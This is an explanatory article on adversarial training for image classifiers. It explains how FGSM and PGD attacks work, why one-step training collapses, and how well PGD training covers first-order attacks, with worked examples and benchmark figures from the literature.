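# Limits of FGSM and PGD adversarial training: can gradient-based attacks cover every relevant perturbation?

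## Adversarial examples and how adversarial training works

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although its correct label has not changed. Developers use adversarial training to make a model robust to such inputs. They create adversarial examples from the training data and train the model on them with the correct labels. Most research on the subject uses image classifiers, partly because an image is a list of numbers that an attacker can shift by small amounts, and partly because a person can see at once whether the picture still shows the same thing.

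Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known adversarial example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They raised or lowered each colour value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in a radiology overview, *Convolutional neural networks*. A person sees no difference between the two pictures.

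In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for deep networks after finding such alterations for every network they studied. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues made the alterations quick enough to compute that networks could be trained on them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulated adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, which is the starting point for most later work.

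Random noise seldom produces an adversarial example. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Alterations about a sixteenth as large, chosen for the specific network, reduced accuracy to zero. An attacker therefore has to search for effective alterations and can use the gradient to guide the search.

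### The loss and its two gradients

A classifier uses its weights θ, a large set of adjustable numbers, to compute a score for each class from an input x. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on x when the correct label is y. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. For the original panda image, the loss is −ln 0.577, or 0.55. For the altered copy, the model gives "panda" a probability of at most 0.7%, so the loss is at least 4.96.

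Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. This gradient has one number per weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The training program lowers the loss by moving all the weights a little in the opposite direction. An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gradient has one number per colour value, and the attacker raises the loss by moving the input along it. Backpropagation computes both gradients.

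Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such tiny changes can shift a model's output so much. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input values, and the attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score. The score then grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007 give an increase of about 10.5. If the attacker chose each direction by coin toss, most of the changes would cancel, and with weights of equal size the score would typically move by about 0.03. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough over short distances for small changes to add up in the same way.

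### Perturbation sets and norms

No classifier can withstand unlimited alteration, since an attacker could simply replace the panda with a gibbon. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation set S, the alterations δ that they assume the attacker may make. Usually S is a norm ball of radius ε: all changes whose size, under a chosen measure, is at most ε. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the general measure, the p-norm, as

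‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the L1 and L2 norms, and letting p grow without limit gives L∞. L0 counts the changed values and is not strictly a norm. For the change δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) to an input with four values, the measures are as follows.

| Measure | What it adds up | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest single change | 0.4 |
| L2 | the square root of the summed squares | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
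| L1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| L0 | the number of values changed | 2 |

An L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while an L0 limit allows large changes to a few pixels. The most common benchmark setting is an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. In this setting, each colour value may change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between dark and bright.

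The choice of S assumes that no change inside it alters the correct label, which limits how large ε can be. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier could then be right. Some tasks need a limit other than size. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that in malware detection the altered program must still do its harm, however much of the file has changed.

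### The min-max objective

With the set fixed, Mądry and colleagues write the aim of adversarial training as

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation, in square brackets, is the search for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss, given fixed weights and one labelled input. E is the average over the data, and the averaged worst-case loss is called the robust loss. The outer minimisation is the search for the weights with the lowest robust loss.

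In practice these become two nested loops. For each batch of inputs, the training program holds the weights fixed and searches S for a damaging perturbation of each input. FGSM does this in one gradient step, while PGD takes many small ones. The program then updates the weights with an ordinary training step on the perturbed inputs and their original labels. It searches again for the next batch because the weights have changed and the old perturbations may no longer be harmful.

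A low robust loss limits the share of inputs on which any allowed perturbation can succeed. A model that misclassifies x + δ gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss there is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The share of vulnerable inputs therefore cannot exceed the robust loss divided by 0.69. A robust loss of 0.07 would leave at most about one input in ten vulnerable, whatever method the attacker used. However, this guarantee requires the true maximum loss over S, which Carlini and colleagues note is usually intractable to compute exactly. Training lowers the loss only at the points its search finds.

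Training with even a crude search for adversarial perturbations, such as FGSM, makes a network more robust than training without one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mix of ordinary and FGSM losses, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size instead left the error rate at 86.2%.

### What the attacker knows

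The perturbation set defines what an attacker may change, and a separate assumption covers what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. FGSM and PGD in their plain form are white-box attacks because they need the model's gradient.

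An attacker without access to a model's gradient can use a transfer attack, which builds adversarial examples against a substitute model and then tries them on the target. This works because different networks share many weaknesses; Szegedy and colleagues found that some examples carried over even to networks trained on separate data. Transfer attacks are less effective than direct ones. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under a seven-step PGD attack on the network itself, to 64.2% when the examples were built on an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when they were built on a copy trained only on ordinary images. Testing with only the last attack would have made the network seem almost immune to adversarial examples.

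Researchers therefore usually test defences with white-box attacks, even where real attackers would know less. Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a defence should hold up when the attacker knows how it works. They add that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse. This is true of robustness itself, because if no point in S fools the model, how an attacker picks a point doesn't matter. But a good test score against a particular white-box attack does not imply black-box robustness, because that attack can fail where a transferred example succeeds.

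### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. An attack can miss points in S that the model misclassifies, and another attack may find them. The measured figure can therefore overestimate the model's accuracy under worst-case perturbations in S, but it can't underestimate it, because every successful attack finds a point in S that the model misclassifies.

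The measured robust accuracy of a model depends on the attack used to test it. At ε = 0.3, one MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 random starting points per image. The last figure is the closest of the three to the true robust accuracy, which may be lower still.

The bound can also be almost useless. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried, so the defence had stopped the known attacks without removing the adversarial examples. Only a proof can give a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and the share of inputs for which such a proof succeeds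 is the certified accuracy.

RobustBench, a public catalogue of defended models, tests its entries with AutoAttack, a standard set of several gradient attacks and one gradient-free attack, which uses only the model's outputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the L∞ 8/255 category is 75.28% accurate under AutoAttack and 93.6% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% on unaltered images for the best ordinary model. So for at least 18 of every 100 images, the robust model classifies the original correctly but misclassifies a nearly identical copy.

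### Three ways coverage can fail

Adversarial training can leave a model vulnerable because the search misses the worst perturbation in the allowed set, the weight update does not remove the weakness found, or the set omits changes that matter. Each problem has a different remedy.

The search can fail by stopping at a local peak of the loss. Mądry and colleagues found that the peaks PGD reached had very similar heights, but conceded that isolated higher ones could exist. The search can also fail through gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer lead to them. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) calls much of the white-box progress reported until then illusory.

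Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the perturbation with the highest loss may not cause an error, even when another perturbation would. Suppose there are ten classes and two possible perturbations. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each, so the model is still right, with a cross-entropy loss of 2.21. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and a single rival 0.51, so the model is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attack that perfectly maximises the loss would therefore choose the harmless perturbation. Robey and colleagues conclude that training on such points doesn't guarantee any gain in robustness. With ten classes, a perfect attack can miss an error in this way only if the highest achievable loss is no more than ln 10, about 2.30, because any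 higher loss means that some rival is more probable than the correct class.

The weight update can fail even when the search succeeds. The usual justification for training at the worst point found is Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the maximising point under certain conditions. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their networks do not meet these conditions, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the conditions are not met because the search is inexact. Latorre et al., in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, give a counterexample in which the update fails even at an exact solution of the inner problem.

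This can happen when two perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, both at zero, and the perturbations have losses 1 + 2u + v and 1 − u + v, so both losses equal 1. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the first loss moves u to −0.2 and v to −0.1, which cuts the first loss to 0.5 but raises the second to 1.1. The worst-case loss has therefore risen, although lowering v alone would have reduced both losses. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training, and Latorre et al. report that ordinary PGD training still does better than their corrected update on networks with common components.

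Even a perfect search and a perfect update would not fix failures caused by the choice of perturbation set. A slight rotation of a photograph can change many pixel values by more than 8/255, which puts the rotated image outside the norm ball, where the maximisation does not search. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-ball model "highly limited" and acknowledge that robustness within it does not imply robustness to more realistic attacks. They defend it as a minimum requirement, arguing that a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly also fail against a less constrained attacker.

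## One-step training with FGSM and why it collapses

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the single step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) by treating the loss near an input as if it were linear. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the n input values, then for a small perturbation δ

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

An L∞ ball of radius ε lets the attacker choose each δᵢ freely between −ε and ε. Each product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, so the best choice under the linear approximation is

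δ = ε · sign(g)

For a linear score, this step is the worst case. Suppose the score of the correct class is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ and ε = 0.1. FGSM lowers x₁ and x₃ by 0.1 and raises x₂ by 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35, the largest drop possible within the ball.

FGSM can fail when the loss is curved. For example, suppose that ε = 1 and that perturbing a single input value by δ changes the loss by δ − 2δ². The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM takes the full step to δ = 1, which lowers the loss by 1 and makes the input easier to classify than the original. The loss is highest at δ = 0.25, where it has risen by 0.125.

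Adversarial training can make this failure worse because it changes the weights, which determine the shape of the loss. An update can lower the loss at the point FGSM picks either by making the model robust throughout the ball or by reshaping the loss so that FGSM picks a harmless point.

### Label leaking and gradient masking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, saw an early sign of this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their FGSM-trained network correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered images but 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered by up to 8/255. They called this label leaking. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the perturbation carries information about that label, and they argued that the network learns to recognise it. They also found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images in Goodfellow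 and colleagues' MNIST network, too few to have been noticed earlier.

Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking vanished when the attack did not use the correct label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking even then. It suggests this happens because, for some perturbation sizes, moving an image along its own gradient lowered the loss, which is consistent with the curved loss described above.

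To avoid leaking, Kurakin and colleagues switched to a one-step attack that moves the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. At ε = 16/255, the network they trained this way was 73.9% accurate against the one-step attack, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. When they split the same attack into many small steps, its accuracy fell to 1.5%, barely above the ordinary network's 0.7%.

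Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, re-examined this network and found gradient masking. The loss from the one-step attack averaged 19% of the loss from an iterative attack on an ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The gradient had become a poor guide to where the loss was high, although it had not shrunk (its average size was 0.17, against 0.10 for the ordinary network).

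The trained network's one-step result was misleading. The direct one-step attack produced an error rate of 26.6%, but perturbations that Tramèr and colleagues computed on a separate, undefended network produced 36.3%, although an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without. They also tried a new attack that spends half of ε on a random step and the other half on a gradient step from the new position. It produced an error rate of 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for two gradient steps, so a random first step helped the attacker more than a step along the network's own gradient.

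Tramèr and colleagues explain the result by noting that one-step training has two very different ideal solutions. Either no point in the ball has a high loss, or such points exist but the one-step attack misses them. Both solutions give a low training loss, so the loss does not distinguish them. Adding the random step to training did not solve the problem in their MNIST test, where the network was over 90% accurate against the random-step attack but 18.0% accurate against 20 steps of PGD.

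Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the perturbations from other networks whose weights stay fixed, so training cannot weaken those perturbations by distorting the network's own loss. Across a set of transferred attacks, the highest error rate of one ImageNet architecture was 44.4% without a defence, 34.5% after ordinary one-step training and 27.0% after ensemble training. The gain did not extend to attackers with full access to the network. Stronger transfer attacks followed, and Tramèr and colleagues added a note in 2020 that the best of them cut their most robust model's accuracy to 22%.

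### Catastrophic overfitting and the random start

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) revived interest in one-step training by showing that a small change could make it work. The method starts each FGSM step from a random point in the ball instead of the original image, then clips the result back into the ball. Tramèr and colleagues had used a more restricted random start and a smaller gradient step. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

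| Training attack | Step size | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| Seven-step PGD | – | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

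The networks that scored zero had first become fairly robust, then lost nearly all robustness to PGD within a short stretch of training. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. When they stopped plain FGSM training before the collapse, they kept 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but accuracy on unaltered images was only 71.14%.

One-step training can produce real robustness when it avoids the collapse. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks with one-step and PGD training, then used an exact verification program to check every perturbation up to ε = 0.1. Certified accuracy was 96.8% for one-step training and 96.7% for PGD training. Verifying these networks at the training radius of 0.3, or verifying networks for larger datasets, took too much computation.

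Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by exposing the network to perturbations throughout the ball, whereas plain FGSM uses only those at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this idea by forcing the perturbations from ten-step PGD onto the corners. The resulting networks were 50.64% accurate under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training on perturbations from inside the ball was not essential.

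They proposed instead that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. For step size α and an input with d values, they showed that the average L2 length is at most

√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this is about 7.1/255 × √d, compared with 8/255 × √d for plain FGSM. With α = 16/255, it rises to 8/255 × √d because every perturbation again ends in a corner. Wong and colleagues' random start failed in this setting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion dropped the random start and shortened the FGSM step to 7/255. With early stopping, accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% for full-length FGSM.

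A shorter step only moves the collapse to a larger perturbation radius. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the random start raised the largest radius at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under attack was zero.

### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured how the shape of the loss changes during the collapse. FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same throughout the ball, so they computed gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

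In a CIFAR-10 run at ε = 8/255, the collapse came around epoch 23. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the one-step search had been almost as good as the multi-step one.

The collapse can occur even in a small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small pixel-level noise. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

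Their fix, GradAlign, adds 1 minus the gradient alignment to the training loss to penalise local curvature. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at a radius of 32/255. However, it requires differentiating through the gradients, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM and removed much of the reason for using one step. GradAlign's success is good evidence that local curvature is necessary for the collapse, but it does not explain why training moves towards curved solutions after avoiding them for 20 epochs.

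### What pushes training towards the collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked for the cause of the collapse in the network's weights. He retrained a standard network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved it every 100 batches, along with a running average of its recent weights. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's PGD accuracy stayed at 44–46% over the same period.

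Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the averaged network to the collapsed one, recomputing the FGSM perturbations along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost 69–77% of its robustness. He concludes that the weights drift in a direction where the training loss is almost flat, so training does nothing to bring them back.

That flatness may be partly due to the loss he used. He trained with label smoothing, which spreads 40% of the target probability across the classes. Even an ideal network then has a loss of roughly 1.5, compared with 2.3 for one that guesses uniformly, so a 7.5% change covers about a sixth of the range that training can affect. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy under the training attack doubled after the collapse, which suggests that training does eventually benefit from it. Pan's measurements show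 that the collapse can begin without such a benefit, but they don't rule out a later one.

On the finer time scale, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions was also a warning sign, declining from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200–300 batches before PGD accuracy fell. Images that the network had classified with the smallest margins tended to lose robustness first. A weak test would have missed the collapse, because accuracy under three small PGD steps rose to 86% while accuracy under ten steps collapsed.

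In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse to the fixed step size. They tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of other lengths. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. The network had adapted to particular distances along the gradient direction and was vulnerable in a region between the original image and the training point, much like the peak at δ = 0.25 in the example above. They call this epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues had reported in 2016 that networks trained at one ε became robust only at that ε, and had drawn a random ε for each image to avoid this.

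SORA varies the step size and adapts its upper limit to the curvature. It compares the gradients before and after the step, and the weight update provides the second gradient with almost no extra computation. If v is the share of the original slope that remains after a step of size α₀, the new limit is α₀/(1 − v), up to a fixed maximum. On the loss δ − 2δ², a trial step of 0.1 reduces the slope from 1 to 0.6, so the formula gives 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which is exactly where the loss peaks. Individual steps can still miss the peak, because real losses are not exactly quadratic and SORA uses a running average of v over many images. Teymourian and colleagues report that a single group of settings prevented collapse across the datasets and architectures they tested.

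Another explanation for the collapse again involves the label information in FGSM perturbations. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker plants a pattern in the training data so that the network later responds to the pattern instead of the image. They argue that FGSM perturbations contain a weak pattern for each class, and that the collapsed network processes this pattern through a separate internal pathway.

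Zhao and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from adding a term to the loss that pushed each perturbation away from the average for its class. Without this term, in one-step training with a random start, accuracy under FGSM rose from 34.3% at the best checkpoint to 76.6% at the end, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 26.0% to zero. With it, the collapse disappeared, and final accuracy under PGD was 34.0%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was only 14.8%, however, so the term prevented a total collapse without producing much robustness. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a collapsed network on unaltered images helped only briefly, and they propose penalising unusually large deviations in the weights instead.

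FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it changes every input value by the full ε, even where the gradient is close to zero. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) suggest that collapse occurs when a few values account for most of the gradient and the L∞ step moves all the others just as far. They measure concentration by (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which for the gradient (2, −1, 0.5) equals 12.25/5.25, or about 2.3 effective values out of three. Their method uses other p-norms to shape the step. When the gradient is more concentrated, it chooses a lower p, which moves low-gradient values less.

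Mehouachi and Jabari motivate the idea with a CIFAR-10 experiment in which L∞ training at 8/255 collapsed and L2 training at 32/255 did not. The two runs differ in perturbation length as well as norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an FGSM step of 8/255 has an L2 length of about 443/255, nearly 14 times that of the L2 perturbation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation, that longer steps make the linear approximation less accurate, would predict the same result. In a separate comparison at 8/255, Mehouachi and Jabari found that values of p of 32 or more delayed the collapse without preventing it. Lower values prevented it but gave less robustness.

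These explanations are largely compatible. In all of them, the FGSM step stops finding high-loss points, and each identifies a different condition that makes this failure more likely: a flat direction in the weights, a fixed step size, a recognisable pattern or an overly long step. No single condition has yet explained every case, and fixes aimed at different conditions have each prevented collapse in some settings.

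### How repaired one-step training compares with PGD training

Published results are hard to compare because training schedules and architectures differ. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than 20 methods under the same conditions, with three runs each at ε = 8/255. The table shows average robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. It also includes Pan's later method, which he tested under the same protocol.

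| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Training time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 min |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 min |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 min |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 min |

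LIET, a one-step method that removes label information during training, comes within half a percentage point of PGD training with weight averaging on all three datasets and takes a little over a third as long on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao also list PGD training without weight averaging, which scores 44.33% on CIFAR-10, lower than many one-step methods. But all the one-step methods in the benchmark use weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with the PGD version that uses it too.

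Pan's method adds two terms to the loss that keep the outputs on original and perturbed images close together. It also checks accuracy under PGD after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy falls more than eight points below its best value. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none collapsed with them. Most of the gain over LIET seems to come from the added loss terms, since the reset never triggered on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet and triggered in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs. That run finished with 50.61% accuracy, compared with 7.94% when Pan raised the threshold to ten points and the reset came an epoch later. Resets cannot keep plain FGSM from collapsing, because its averaged weights eventually drift as well.

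The benchmark averages make one-step training look more reliable than it is. Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, so a network that collapses later in training can still score well. Selecting by PGD accuracy can also miss a collapse. ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to stay locally linear, averaged 50.7% under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points between runs. At least one of its three runs must have had almost no robustness left, which the PGD test did not detect.

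For some repairs, the gap to PGD training also widens at larger radii. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.24% accuracy under PGD for FGSM training with a random start and early stopping, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. The main uncertainty about the newest methods is how often they still collapse. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are statistically consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In one run without resets, he found that PGD accuracy stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test images disappeared. His reset rule would not have detected this failure.

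## PGD training and the claim that it covers all first-order attacks

FGSM training collapses when the gradient at the original image becomes a poor predictor of the loss elsewhere in the ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) reduces this problem by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues made PGD the standard way to find adversarial examples for training. They argued that a network trained to resist PGD would resist every first-order attack, meaning any attack that uses only the loss and its gradient. If they were right, developers would not need to retrain their models for each new gradient attack.

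### How PGD works

For an image x with label y, PGD works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point in the perturbation set around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move each input value by a small amount α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
3. If the new point lies outside the perturbation set, replace it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
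4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and return the last point.

If gₜ is the gradient at the current point xₜ and Π is the projection, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ) )

For an L∞ ball, the projection clips each value. Suppose a colour value is 100 out of 255, ε is 8 and α is 2, so the value must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection clips to 108. For an L2 ball, the projection scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε.

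On the curved loss δ − 2δ², PGD's small steps get close to the peak that FGSM overshoots. With ε = 1, FGSM jumped to δ = 1, where the loss was 1 lower than at δ = 0. PGD with α = 0.1 and a random start at −0.3 reaches 0.3 in six steps. The slope is negative there, so PGD steps back to 0.2 and then alternates between the two points. At both points the loss is 0.12 higher than at δ = 0, close to the peak of 0.125.

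Cevher (2023), in the EPFL lecture course *Mathematics of Data*, points out that the name "projected gradient descent" is wrong, because the attacker increases the loss, which makes the method gradient ascent. He adds that practitioners usually prefer signed steps to steps proportional to the gradient. Mądry and colleagues chose signed steps because they make the step size α easier to set, since every input value moves by exactly α whether its gradient is large or small.

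"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used seven steps of 2/255 in a ball of radius 8/255 to train on CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of 0.01 in a ball of radius 0.3 to train on MNIST. The MNIST search can move a pixel value by at most 0.4, but the ball is 0.6 wide, so a value that starts in the lowest third of its range cannot reach the top in 40 steps. This may be one reason the MNIST network's accuracy fell from 93.2% against a 40-step attack to 91.8% against a 100-step attack.

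Training runs PGD once per image in each pass through the data. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting it several times, because each image gets a new random start in the next pass. The main drawback is the amount of computation. With a seven-step search, each batch takes eight gradient computations, seven for the search and one to update the weights, compared with two for FGSM.

### The evidence for a universal first-order attack

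The loss of a deep network can have many peaks inside the ball, and a search that only goes uphill may stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The pattern held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the peaks were much lower in the latter.

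The runs reached more than one peak. Their endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the perturbations were almost at right angles to one another. Along a straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some perturbations even pointed against the gradient at the original image, which is the opposite of the direction in which FGSM steps.

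Mądry and colleagues concluded that the loss has many separate local maxima of similar height within the ball, so a search does well whichever one it reaches. They conjectured that no attack using only input gradients would find significantly higher maxima than PGD. On this view, PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, and a network that resists it should also resist other first-order attacks.

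The 100,000 restarts are strong evidence against high peaks that are easy to reach. If one start in 20,000 had led to such a peak, the chance of missing it would have been less than 1%. The restarts are much weaker evidence against peaks that few starting points lead to. Suppose a search reaches a high peak only if 20 specific values, out of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, each start in a particular half of their range, while the rest can start anywhere. That region fills about a millionth of the ball, and 100,000 random starts would miss it 91% of the time.

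Mądry and colleagues argued that even if the loss had isolated, much higher peaks, other first-order attackers would also struggle to find them. The conjecture is therefore about what gradient attacks can find, and it could hold for a network that still has many adversarial examples.

Mądry and colleagues compared this restriction to one in cryptography, where a cipher only has to withstand attackers whose computation grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. They limited the attacker to first-order information instead, arguing that nearly all optimisation in machine learning relies on it. But the cryptographic limit allows any method that an attacker could run in the available time, whereas theirs excludes some methods that need little computation, such as trying inputs and comparing the outputs.

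Madry and colleagues expected attackers without gradients to do worse because they have less information. This is reasonable when the gradients are informative. Under gradient masking, however, an attacker can do better by ignoring the defended model's gradient, as Tramèr and colleagues found when perturbations transferred from another model beat a direct attack.

### How well the trained networks performed

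Mądry and colleagues trained a small and a wide version of the same CIFAR-10 network in three ways. The table gives the networks' accuracy at ε = 8/255.

| Network and training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Small, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Small, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
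| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained networks did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones but failed completely under PGD. The PGD-trained networks lost accuracy gradually as the attack became stronger, as one would expect if the gradients were still informative. They were at least as accurate at smaller radii as at the training radius, so they did not have the epsilon overfitting that Teymourian and colleagues found after FGSM training.

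The MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack, whereas without adversarial training even FGSM cut accuracy to 6.4%. Mądry and colleagues considered the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" and published both networks' code as a challenge to other researchers.

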